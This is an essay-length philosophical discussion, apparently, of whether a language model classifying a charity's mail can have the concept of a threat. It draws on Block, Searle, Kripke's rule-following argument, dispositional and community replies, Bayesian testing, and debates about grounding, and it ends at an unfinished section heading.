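Its absence matters most where there is another explanation of the behaviour. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, the brilliant moves are no evidence of his intelligence. Developers trained the charity's model on text by people who have the concept of a threat, and then rewarded answers that people approved of, so it could conceivably be passing on other people's judgements in a more complicated way. Block says that a machine built by intelligent people would still have an intelligence of its own if it had its own ways of learning and solving problems. But the claim that we know of no relevant difference needs a defence for the model that it doesn't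 need for the clerk.

Van Dijk and colleagues also caution that the same correct answer may not measure the same thing in a person and in a model. Puzzles like the one about the mislabelled bag come from tests of whether children understand other people's beliefs. Adults know from experience that answering them involves keeping two conflicting beliefs apart, but a model might get the answer from relations between the words in the question.

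Even where the parity argument works, it shows only that we are justified in crediting the model with the concept, and a justified belief can be wrong. If the model flagged only physical threats and no blackmail came up for a month, the staff would be justified in crediting it with the concept, but mistaken.

### The argument from interpretation

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to close the gap between being justified in attributing a mental state and being right. If we see a woman running towards a bus stop, we can say that she wants to catch the bus, and predict that she will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about her nerves and muscles. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, held that talk of mental states needs no justification beyond helping a community achieve its goals. An argument along these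 lines has three premises.

1. To credit something with beliefs and concepts is to describe it in a way that lets us predict and explain what it does.
2. Such a description is correct if it predicts reliably over an open range of cases and no rival description does better.
3. Describing the model as having our concept of a threat meets this standard.
4. So the model has our concept.

One can accept this argument without attributing minds to every system. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover, which engineers can land better by using a physical model than by attributing desires to it. But they think that talking about what a language model "knows" or "confuses" often helps people phrase requests and explain errors.

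But van Dijk and colleagues don't accept premise 2 as it stands. They hold that whether we should attribute mental states to something depends on how useful doing so is to us, not on whether the states are actual properties of it. They add that scientists may reasonably decline to attribute mental states to models because doing so fits badly with theories in neighbouring fields. The manager could then be right to say that the model has the concept of a threat, and a neuroscientist could be right not to. This defends how people talk about the model, but it doesn't establish that the model shares our concept.

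Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, are more realist about grammar. They treat linguistic structures as "Real Patterns", Dennett's term for regularities that are real because they allow us to describe and predict. They also think that long, coherent conversations with the leading models make it hard to maintain that these models don't understand language at all, even if they understand it differently from us. They give more weight, though, to experiments that intervene on a model's internal representations. Some of the critics they answer, including Philip Resnik, accept that the models' linguistic behaviour is striking but point out that matching human behaviour doesn't show what mechanism produces it.

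Premise 3 is also harder to establish than it looks. If nobody sends blackmail, "has our concept of a threat" and "has the concept of a threat of violence" predict the model's decisions equally well. To say that no rival interpretation predicts them better, an interpreter has to consider messages that haven't arrived, so the interpretive argument needs the strong form of agreement.

### What Turing proposed

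Many readers attribute the agreement view to Alan Turing, who proposed an imitation game in 1950. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block interprets the game as a behaviourist definition of intelligence.

As Shieber describes it, Turing proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with the question whether they can pass his test. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes a radio broadcast in which Turing says that his question is "not the same" as whether machines think, but near enough for present purposes. Dennett regrets that philosophers have used the proposal to haggle over definitions, which Turing hoped it would prevent. The philosopher James Moor replied to Turing that nobody can judge whether a replacement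 is adequate without comparing it with the original question.

Turing didn't offer an analysis of what it is to have a concept. A judge could talk to a machine for an hour without mentioning threats. Turing predicted only that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A defender of the agreement view can use Turing's method, which lets the judge ask anything, but has to argue separately for a conclusion about concepts.

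### Block's table

Block tries to refute even the best version of the behavioural view. He removes the judges, because people are too easy to fool, and considers the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any verbal input. Then he describes a machine that would have this capacity without being intelligent.

Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. To keep the responses consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the questioner types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next sentence. It would have a sensible reply to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) notes that such a machine would be possible even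 if nobody knew the answers, as long as there were a fact about what a given person would say next at each point in each possible conversation.

Corrections and explanations don't help expose the machine, because they are sentences that the table can also contain. If the questioner asks why the cable warning isn't a threat, the table contains a good explanation that somebody wrote in advance.

In an example from McDermott, the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program would store the name and use one rule to recall it. The table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio. Likewise, nothing inside the machine connects its entries for blackmail about photographs with its entries for blackmail about debts. If a concept is what a thinker uses to sort cases, the machine has none, because every case is already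 on its list. The table is therefore an even clearer counterexample about concepts than about intelligence.

The table would be enormous even for a short conversation. Block guesses that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, though he admits the number is arbitrary. The machine needs a reply to each possible first question, which makes 10¹⁵ entries. Each of these may be followed by any of 10¹⁵ second questions, which makes 10³⁰, and *n* questions require 10¹⁵ⁿ. Six questions, which a person could type in a few minutes, require 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

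Block allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each of the fifty questions reduces this to 10⁷⁵⁰. McDermott allows longer and more varied inputs, and estimates that there are 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possibilities at each turn. Fifty turns then require more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries, somewhat more than the figure he gives.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation a memorizing machine could sustain. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which is about 17 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A memory as big as the universe, storing one bit in every Planck volume (a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus), would run out after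 about 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add less than a second. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the memory and return reduces the limit to about 27 seconds.

Block had anticipated the objection about size. He replies that behaviourists offered an account of what intelligence is, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such an account.

McDermott objects instead that the table might not be as stupid as it looks. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind, and we are willing to credit it with mental states. Automatic transformations could, in principle, convert the program into a vast table that behaves the same way for an hour. McDermott thinks we should then credit the table with the same mental states, because it is only an optimised version of the program.

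This shows that calling the machine a toaster isn't an argument. But a transformation that preserves a program's answers may not preserve what we valued in the program. A printed list of squares gives the same answers as a program that multiplies each number by itself, without multiplying anything.

### Searle's room

In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following books of rules. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle says that nothing in it does. He means the example to count against any program that works by manipulating symbols, however sophisticated, which is a much broader target than Block's.

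The standard reply is that the person is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the books and would still not understand Chinese. Van Dijk and colleagues instead point out that nobody outside could tell if a fluent speaker took the person's place, and that the example relies on an idea of "real" understanding without explaining it. The first point doesn't weaken Searle's argument, which depends on the two cases looking the same from outside. The second point is fair, because Searle needs to say what the fluent speaker has that the room lacks, and the answer can't be more behaviour.

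The strength of the example depends on what is in the books. If they list an answer to every question, the room is Block's table, and the same verdict is reasonable. If they contain rules compact enough to exist, the rules have to provide for keeping track of names, recognising that a blackmailer wants something, and answering questions that their author never considered. It is then much less obvious that nothing in the room grasps anything. Block once came close to Searle's position. He described a robot that works out what a person would say from a description of that person's psychology, and wrote that it was "hardly obvious" that the robot was thinking. Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far.

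### How the table threatens each form

The weak form requires agreement only on the cases tried, so a table listing those cases with the right answers satisfies it. If a tester publishes 1,000 messages, a file of 1,000 lines will pass, however varied the messages are. Simple tricks can work too. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that looks for key words. Told "My father is afraid of everybody", it asks what else comes to mind about your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

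It is therefore better to treat agreement on the cases tried as evidence for the strong form than as the same thing as having a concept. Shieber's calculation then helps the defender, because a tester who can ask anything has so many possible conversations to choose from that no memory could hold all the answers. Even a short unscripted conversation therefore rules out a pure lookup table. This works only if the questions are hard to predict. Most of the charity's mail is about rent and opening hours, and a modest list of stored answers could cover much of it.

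Only a complete table threatens the strong form, because a smaller one fails as soon as someone asks about a case that isn't on it. Even Block's machine fails after an hour, but he replies that people die and can't continue forever either. A defender can say that death and forgetfulness limit people's performance and not their competence. Block concedes that people may have an unlimited capacity in this sense and that his machine doesn't. But to describe that capacity, the defender has to separate a speaker's language mechanisms from her memory and motives, so the account no longer relies on behaviour alone.

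Whether the table refutes the strong form therefore depends on what its defender claims. If she claims that having a concept just is agreeing with us in every possible case, a merely possible table refutes her, unless she accepts that the table has the concept. If she claims only that any system that could actually exist and would agree with us in every case has the concept, the table is irrelevant. Shieber (2007) gives a similar reply about intelligence. He grants that Block is right in principle, but argues that passing the Turing test can give overwhelming statistical evidence that a machine isn't relying on a giant table. He doesn't claim to have shown that passing is sufficient for intelligence, only that Block's argument doesn't show it to be insufficient.

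A model with limited memory can't have memorised all its answers, but it could still be following a short rule that differs from ours, such as the physical-harm rule. Such a model could talk sensibly for hours before anybody thought to ask about blackmail, where its rule and ours give different answers.

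## The view that no finite agreement settles which concept is meant

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that every word has rival rules like the physical-harm rule, and that even a complete record of a person's behaviour and thoughts wouldn't show which rule she was following. He drew the argument from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules and published it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as the argument that struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and thought Wittgenstein might not approve of how he had put it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

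### Plus and quus

Suppose you have done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who says that you should have answered 5, if you want to go on using "+" as you always have. He suggests that by "+" you have always meant a function called quus:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both below 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

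Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10. Even if you had correctly done all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, every answer would fit quus as well as plus. The functions differ for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5 because neither number is below 57.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks whether "+", as you used it, stood for addition. He admits that his suggestion is wild, but says that if it is false, something about you must make it false, and he asks what that is. His argument goes roughly as follows.

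1. If you meant plus, some fact about you made it so.
2. That fact has to rule out quus. It also has to show why 125 is the answer you should give, and not just the one you feel like giving.
3. Your past answers don't rule out quus, because they fit both functions.
4. Instructions you gave yourself don't rule it out, because they consist of more words or thoughts, and you could have meant those in a deviant way too.
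5. Feelings and mental images don't tell you what to do with 68 and 57.
6. Your dispositions to answer don't supply the fact, and neither does anything else about you.
7. So no fact made it the case that you meant plus.
8. The same argument works for every word and every speaker, now as well as in the past. So nobody ever means anything by a word.

Kripke illustrates step 4 with marbles. Perhaps you learnt to add by making one heap of *x* marbles and another of *y*, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes the underlying question about your intention to apply the same function as before: "But who is to say what function this was?"

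The argument would matter less for language models if it applied only to words. The philosopher Colin McGinn thought Kripke hadn't extended it to concepts, and doubted that he could, because someone who switches to a different concept isn't misusing the old one. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, replies that any representation, in speech or in thought, is correct of some things and not of others. We can therefore ask what makes it correct of those things, whether it is a spoken word, a brain state or, presumably, a network state.

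### How this differs from doubt about induction

In ordinary doubt about induction, there is a fact, but the evidence so far doesn't guarantee it. For example, a woman who has drawn 1,000 white marbles from a bag may wonder whether the next one will be white. That marble already has a colour, and she could find out what it is by tipping out the bag.

Kripke's sceptic grants you perfect memory and full knowledge of everything you have done, thought and felt, and says you still won't find what you meant. If he is right, more evidence wouldn't help, because there was never a fact to find. Boghossian therefore calls the problem constitutive, since it concerns what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", not how anyone knows that she does. Similarly, a developer who has saved every weight and output of a network still has to explain why any of it amounts to the network having the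 concept of a threat.

Hardly anyone accepts the sceptic's conclusion. Kripke calls it "insane and intolerable", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Boghossian points out that if every claim about what a sentence means is false, then no sentence means anything, including the one that states the conclusion. The argument must therefore contain a mistake, but philosophers disagree about what it is.

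### Dispositions

A popular reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed to give the sum. If someone had asked you for 68 + 57 last year, you would have said 125. You had that disposition before anyone asked, just as salt is soluble even if nobody has put it in water. The strong form of the agreement view also relies on what a system would say in untried cases, so Kripke's objections to this reply threaten that view too.

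One objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you aren't disposed to give their sum. Kripke moves the threshold so that quus agrees with plus for every number you could cope with and gives 5 after that. Boghossian isn't convinced, because it can still be true that you would call a horse at Alpha Centauri a "horse" if you survived the trip, even though you would probably die on the way. Physicists also state laws about ideal gases without knowing everything else that would be true if gases were ideal. But he admits that some idealisations are illegitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't give it the ability to do so. Nobody has a general account of which idealisations are allowed. Anyone who says that a model would add thousand-digit numbers correctly if it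 had more memory needs a reason to think that this idealisation is legitimate when the tortoise one isn't.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. If a man's dispositions fix what he means, and he regularly forgets to carry the one, then he means some other function, for which his wrong sums are correct. Similarly, in Boghossian's example, someone who would call a horsey-looking cow a "horse" on a dark night means "horse or cow" by the word. Counting only what people would say in good conditions could avoid this, but those conditions would have to be specified without already using ideas like meaning and belief. Boghossian argues that this can't be done, because what a person takes a bird to be depends on what else she believes. She might call a currawong, an Australian bird, a magpie because she thinks that magpies are the only birds nearby, or because she trusts the Pope and he says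 it is one. The list of such beliefs is endless, and ruling them all out requires saying what makes a belief a belief about magpies, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Kripke mainly objects that a disposition settles only what you will say, while meaning plus by "+" settles what you should say. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, agrees, and notes that we don't say that salt does as it ought when it dissolves. Boghossian thinks a good enough account of a mind working properly might connect the two. Other philosophers deny that what you mean by a word implies anything about what you should do. The objection from error is stronger because it doesn't depend on who is right about this.

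Kripke also considers whether a machine could embody the right function. Machines break down, and he says the designer's intention determines whether an output is a fault or a correct step in some other program. This works for a pocket calculator. A language model's developers also know what they wanted, but training doesn't copy their intention into the network, so their intention doesn't settle which rule the network follows.

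### Simplicity and naturalness

Plus is simpler than quus, and scientists generally prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data. Kripke replies that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function the speaker means.

The American philosopher David Lewis answered that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. Green things, for example, have more in common than "grue" things, which are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. On his view, roughly, a word means the most natural candidate that fits its use well enough. Naturalness is then part of what makes it true that you meant plus, as well as evidence that you did.

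If such degrees of naturalness exist, this answer deals well with quus but is less helpful with "threat". A category limited to violence is at least as natural as one that also includes exposure, dismissal and eviction, and may well be more natural. Naturalness therefore gives little reason to think that a model has the staff's concept of a threat rather than the narrower one.

### The community

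In his solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke accepts that no fact makes it true that you mean plus. He then describes when people are entitled to say that you do. A teacher may say that a pupil means plus once his answers have agreed with hers often enough, and may take it back if he starts answering 5. Kripke thinks that for someone considered entirely on his own, there is no difference between being right and seeming right to himself.

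Boghossian objects that the teacher's test doesn't really depend on agreement. If the teacher knew she was drunk, she wouldn't insist that the pupil agree with her before crediting him with the concept of addition. She cares whether he gives the sum, and that condition involves only the pupil. Kripke can't object that the word "sum" needs interpreting, because he uses ordinary words in the same way to describe his own solution.

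Other philosophers have treated the community's practice as the fact that settles which concept is meant. On this view, which Crispin Wright once defended, correct use is whatever use the community agrees on, and people correct anyone who strays from it. But Simon Blackburn and others object that a whole community could go wrong without any collusion. Boghossian argues that if a cow on a dark night can fool one person into calling it a horse, it can fool 17,000 people with similar eyesight. If everyone makes the same mistake, nobody will correct it, so the community's word "horse" would still mean "horse or cow".

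A community could also follow a deviant rule without making any mistakes by its own standards. The sums that people have done so far contain a largest number, and a version of quus with a threshold above that number fits all of them, including every correction that a teacher ever made. Wright (1984) held that a community's practice supports a thinner notion of correctness, but that a community does no better than a single speaker at establishing objective meaning.

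### Rejecting the demand for an interpretation

John McDowell challenges the sceptic's assumption that understanding always involves an interpretation, which Wittgenstein denies in §201. Without that assumption, the sceptic cannot fairly ask how you interpreted each instruction or thought you mention. McDowell says it is a mistake to try to build meaning out of a deeper level of behaviour and feelings at which nothing yet counts as correct or incorrect. A person who has learnt arithmetic understands "68 + 57" as asking for the sum, and McDowell thinks no further fact has to make it so.

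Boghossian also thinks we can take facts about meaning as basic. Kripke calls this response "desperate" and the state it treats as basic "mysterious", but he never shows that facts about meaning must consist of facts of some other kind. However, Boghossian criticises McDowell's further claim that meaning requires a communal practice. If correctness is basic, as McDowell accepts, it is unclear why it should depend on other people.

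*Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* takes seriously the objection that McDowell revives a kind of platonism that Wittgenstein had attacked, roughly the idea that a rule already contains all its steps. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* raises a difficulty that matters more for trained systems, which is that people who treat meaning as basic struggle to explain how a learner who starts without concepts acquires any. McDowell's view may be true of adults who already speak a language, but it gives a developer no way to tell whether a network has acquired concepts.

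### Knowing how to go on

Ginsborg looks for a position between reducing meaning to dispositions and treating facts about meaning as basic. Kripke assumes that you can be confident that 68 + 57 is 125 only because you are confident that you meant plus. She thinks you can be entitled to that answer without first settling what you meant.

Ginsborg imagines a child who has learnt to count by twos by copying other people. The child says "40, 42", and someone asks whether she should have said 43. She may not know what 40 plus 2 is, or be able to say what her steps have in common, but she insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg thinks the child can legitimately claim that 42 is appropriate after what she has already said, even though she isn't relying on a rule. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity. On her account, you mean addition if you are disposed to give answers like 125 and take each one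 to be appropriate, in this way, to your earlier answers.

*Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* objects that this supposed middle way is a version of either the dispositional view or the view that meaning is basic. Suppose another child says 43 with equal assurance. If a sense of what fits is only a feeling that comes with a disposition, she has one too, and nothing makes her wrong. If that sense is already a thought about what is correct, Ginsborg has to explain how a child can have that thought.

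Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, asks how creatures otherwise like us could have begun to follow rules. They would first become sensitive to patterns, as animals do through conditioning. Acting together would make them aware of a pattern as something they had in common. Because they also taught and learnt from one another, they would come to treat disagreement about what fitted the pattern as a sign that at least one of them had gone wrong, and so they would have something to get right.

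Pettit thinks people can follow a rule without consulting it each time. He compares them to a cowboy who strolls behind his cattle and steps in only when an animal strays. Habit may lead you to mistake a pepper for a tomato, but biting into it makes you look again. This suggests checking whether a model reconsiders a judgement that conflicts with its other judgements.

The philosopher Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's story may be circular, because it may already assume that the creatures can follow rules. The story also explains only how people notice mistakes they disagree about. Comparing judgments across generations gives them more chances to disagree, but they would still miss a deviation that everyone shares.

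### A problem of evidence

Even if one of these replies is right and there is a fact about which function a learner follows, we still have to find out which function it is. The standard method is to start with the odds that the learner follows plus rather than quus, and multiply them by a ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of that evidence if she follows plus, divided by its probability if she follows quus.

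Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 for plus. She then gets 1,000 sums right, all with numbers below 57. Each correct answer is equally probable under plus and quus, so each ratio is 1, and the odds are still 99 to 1. Next she answers 125 to 68 + 57. Suppose this has a probability of 0.99 if she follows plus, which allows for slips, and 0.001 if she follows quus. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, so this one answer raises the odds to 99 × 990, about 98,000 to 1.

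But it doesn't distinguish addition from a quus function whose threshold is 100, since that function also gives 125. The next table splits the original 1 per cent of doubt equally between the two thresholds. The last column is the product of the first two, rescaled to add up to 100 per cent.

| Function | Probability before | Chance of answering 125 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 99% | 0.99 | 99.497% |
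| Quus, threshold 57 | 0.5% | 0.001 | 0.0005% |
| Quus, threshold 100 | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.5025% |

The odds for plus against both rivals together have only doubled, from 99 to 1 to about 198 to 1. Asking for 168 + 57 would test for the higher threshold, and asking for 4,000,000 + 57 would test for every threshold up to four million. The choice of cases therefore matters much more than their number, as it did in the charity's inbox.

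Testing more cases does help to estimate how often a model will make mistakes on similar material. If it gets 1,000 randomly chosen messages right, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such messages is below 0.3 per cent. That may be all the manager needs for planning her week, but she can't infer from it which concept the model has. In the inbox described earlier, a model using the physical-harm rule would get two messages in a thousand wrong, so it would have about a 14 per cent chance of making no mistakes on a random thousand.

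Someone has to think of a rival before they can choose good cases to test it. Even then, other rivals will remain untested, such as a function that differs from plus only when one of the numbers contains the digits 6835. No finite list of questions can exclude them all. This part of Kripke's argument holds even if there is a fact about what people mean.

### What to expect of a learner

We haven't tested a child who has mastered small sums on every sum, but we don't worry that she might be following quus, because a great many children have learnt to add from small numbers and, apart from slips, gone on to larger ones in the same way. Starting odds of 99 to 1 in favour of addition are therefore, if anything, too cautious.

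A network is built and trained differently from a child, and we have less experience with others like it. Some networks have learned rules that no teacher would expect from a child, as BERT did when it used words like "not" to choose between arguments. Suppose we are so unsure about a network that we start with even odds between addition and a quus-like rule. A thousand small sums leave the odds even. An answer of 125 to 68 + 57 raises them to 990 to 1 against the original quus. The odds against a version with a threshold of 100 are still even, while for the child they are 99 to 1. Doubts about the learner therefore matter most in untested cases.

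There are also reasons to be less sceptical about networks. A model that learns from people's writing is trained on much more than a thousand small sums, because that writing also contains large sums, explanations of carrying and stories about blackmail. Training may also favour simple rules, although what is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. If several models with similar training have dealt well with blackmail, it is more reasonable to expect the same of the next one, but that record is less relevant if the next model is trained by a new method.

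### Rule-following in the training of AI systems

The philosophers Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya apply Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to the alignment problem, which they understand to be that a machine may carry out an instruction in ways people didn't expect. They ask only how to make machines' performance match people's expectations, and set aside whether machines think or have goals.

Suppose someone tells a system to store oranges as efficiently as possible and it squeezes them flat. The developers could forbid squeezing, or list everything else they care about, such as keeping the juice inside the oranges. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya think that neither approach can be complete, because nobody can foresee every case and people differ over how to apply the extra instructions too. They say people usually manage to understand one another because they share psychological traits, social groups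 and a culture. They propose three ways of giving machines something comparable:

- The machine observes people who understand one another giving and carrying out instructions in many situations, along with information about their backgrounds.
- Trainers tell the machine whether it has carried out an instruction satisfactorily, but not why, and it learns how these verdicts vary with the trainers' backgrounds.
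- Developers build separate systems for different groups of people, who may expect different things from the same instruction.

They are right that adding instructions won't remove every misunderstanding. But they also say that the alignment problem doesn't arise when a machine turns what it has observed into rules of its own. That can't be right, because a machine that has observed a thousand small sums could form the rule for either plus or quus.

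Withholding explanations is also a doubtful policy. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya fear that explaining a verdict would bring back the problem of interpretation. An explanation can be interpreted in several ways, but evidence can be useful without excluding every rival interpretation. If a trainer says that a letter is a threat because the sender will expose the reader unless she signs, this is hard to reconcile with the physical-harm rule, whereas a bare "satisfactory" does much less to exclude that rule.

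Including trainers from different backgrounds should help where they disagree, for example over whether a remark is menacing or just formal. It does less to rule out the possibility that the machine has learned a rule none of them follows. Trainers from fifty countries could agree about every open threat, but if they never show the machine any blackmail, it could still learn a rule that doesn't count blackmail as a threat.

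Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya also say that machines, unlike people, apply rules without psychological, social or cultural influences and can't improvise. This describes a calculator better than a language model, which learns from text shaped by those influences.

They leave their proposals for others to test and concede that none of the proposals settles how to apply a rule in a situation that is new to everyone. Suppose a chess player has one minute for each move and knocks over some pieces on his turn. Does the time he spends putting them back count? If the rules don't cover this, players may disagree, and someone has to decide. By contrast, the sum 68 + 57 may be new to a learner, but people who can add agree on the answer as soon as they work it out, so we can at least check whether a model agrees with them.

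## The view that concepts need contact with the world or a place in a community

Suppose the charity's model adds as people do and sorts every message the staff can devise as they would. Some philosophers would still deny that it has the concept of a threat, because its words have only ever been connected to other words. Others would deny it because the model doesn't belong to the community of people who call things threats, get challenged and sometimes back down. But belonging to a community can also make concepts easier to have, because people can use many words they only half understand and rely on others for the rest. Perhaps a model can do this too.

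### The octopus and the two worlds

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly. Its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it find a coconut, because it knows which words go with "coconut" but knows those words, too, only by the words that appear around them. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) summarise and reject the conclusion that text alone can't teach a system what words refer to, however well it predicts text, and that without this knowledge the system has no meanings.

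The coconut example might show only a practical handicap. Someone who has read about durians but never seen one could fail to find one in a market, but we wouldn't say the word meant nothing to her. *Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) makes a more general argument, which treats a language as a one-to-one pairing of concepts with words. It argues that word meanings and grammar make some words more likely than others after a given context, and that a model learns these probabilities in training but never learns the concepts or the pairing.

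Two communities might live in worlds so different that they have no concepts in common, yet happen to have the same number of concepts and matching word probabilities. They might also use the same words, since which sound goes with which concept is a convention. A model trained on one community's text couldn't determine whether a word stood for that community's concept or the other's. Asking for 68 + 57 distinguishes quus from addition, but in this case every typed question would get the same answer in both worlds.

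Such double readings are easy to find for a small amount of text. The sentences "An A is bigger than a B. A B is bigger than a C. A C can go down a D" fit elephants, dogs, mice and holes, but they also fit lakes, ponds, puddles and drains. Adding "An A never forgets" seems to rule out lakes, unless "forgets" means "dries up". A reader who takes the text to be about lakes has to reinterpret more words with each new sentence, and it isn't obvious that anyone could do this for a whole language.

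Nissani thinks our word probabilities could occur in a world with different concepts because "what exists, is possible". But their existence shows only that they are possible in a world with our concepts. My fingerprint exists, but it doesn't follow that a horse could have it. He also leaves out synonyms and words with several meanings, which would make a second reading hard to maintain.

Some evidence suggests that text narrows the possible readings considerably. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2017 in which researchers translated between languages by lining up what models had learnt from text in each, without telling the models which words corresponded. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that this would have been impossible if the models had learnt only how words relate to one another. But English and German speakers live in the same world, and matching "dog"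 with "Hund" still connects one word to another. Søgaard claims only "weak" reference for models, meaning reference to some representation of things, such as images, rather than to the things themselves.

### Concepts that connect to the senses

In *Distinctively Human*, Fisher uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of concepts to say what a text-only model lacks. Someone who knows that lavender is a purple plant can infer that some plants are purple. She can use the same concept to decide whether to plant lavender by her front door. She pictures it there, imagines the bees humming as she leaves in the morning, and remembers that it grows well in south-facing places. According to Shea, a concept is a label that she can combine with others in thought and that connects directly to what she has stored from sight, smell, movement and feeling. She doesn't have to put the bees into words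 before they influence her decision. Shea calls this "plug and play".

Fisher concludes that language models have no concepts, "at least for now". She argues that they can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so. She adds that they seem to produce likely sequences of words that happen to express facts about lavender, rather than recall those facts. This second point is less secure than the first because it is about a model's internal workings, which she calls a black box.

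It is also unclear how many connections to the world a concept needs. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from infancy, though she had touch and smell, and she took a degree and wrote books in English. Requiring such connections seems more reasonable for "lavender" than for "threat", which has no particular look or scent.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill object that the octopus argument assumes that words get their meaning from what they refer to. "Justice" has no object to point at. People can think about an accordion the size of an aphid, which doesn't exist, or a perpetual motion machine, which can't. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps are physically like. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. All of these would be stamps because someone pays for them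 and attaches them to letters to have the letters delivered.

On this view, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its role among other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery. "Threat" fits the view well. A threat can be a shout, a polite remark about a wooden house or a brick with no note, but all of these involve a harm, someone to be frightened and usually something the sender wants. Text is full of such relations, and Piantadosi and Hill think a model can recover them. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements, just as people's concepts produced the text.

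They still count reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. The octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", including what coconuts look like, and learning this would enrich a concept it already had. People's concept of water grew in the same way when chemists discovered its composition.

They also say that a thinker with the right relations between concepts can work out what a concept refers to. The lakes and puddles show that relations alone may not be enough, but a system may need very few links to the world. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on text had learned much of how colours are arranged relative to one another, and could match that arrangement to real colours after a few examples.

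### Cameras and tools

Bender and Koller's argument is about systems that have only text. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, gives a typical exchange in which GPT-3 described green as refreshing and vibrant, then repeated the description when asked which of two objects in front of the screen was green. He admits that the test was unfair, since GPT-3 couldn't see the objects. Leading systems now accept photographs, so they can at least attempt the test. Many can also search files, or write a program, run it and fix it when it fails, in which case they are corrected by the program's failure rather than by someone's opinion of their answer.

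These developments weaken the objection that a model's words connect only to other words, but they help more with some concepts than with others. Running programs gives a system contact with programs, and photographs show it what lavender looks like, but neither does much to correct its use of "threat". If it wrongly flags the biscuit joke as a threat, the only sign of the mistake is a person saying so.

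In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models avoid the problem of connecting symbols to the world rather than solve it, because they use content that people have already connected. Their analysis compares two sets of statements for each situation *h*. *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) contains what an ideally placed person could conclude from reliable content, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) contains what a person would take the model's output to say. The output is sound if everything in the second set is also in the first. A model's output could be sound in every situation even if the model had no access of its own to the world. Sound output could also be wrong, if the reliable content contained the same mistake. The analysis leaves out experience on the model's side, so it fits a text-only system better than one with a camera.

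Contact with the world also doesn't solve the charity's original problem, because a system that had watched a thousand assaults on film could still treat only violence as a threat.

### Being open to challenge

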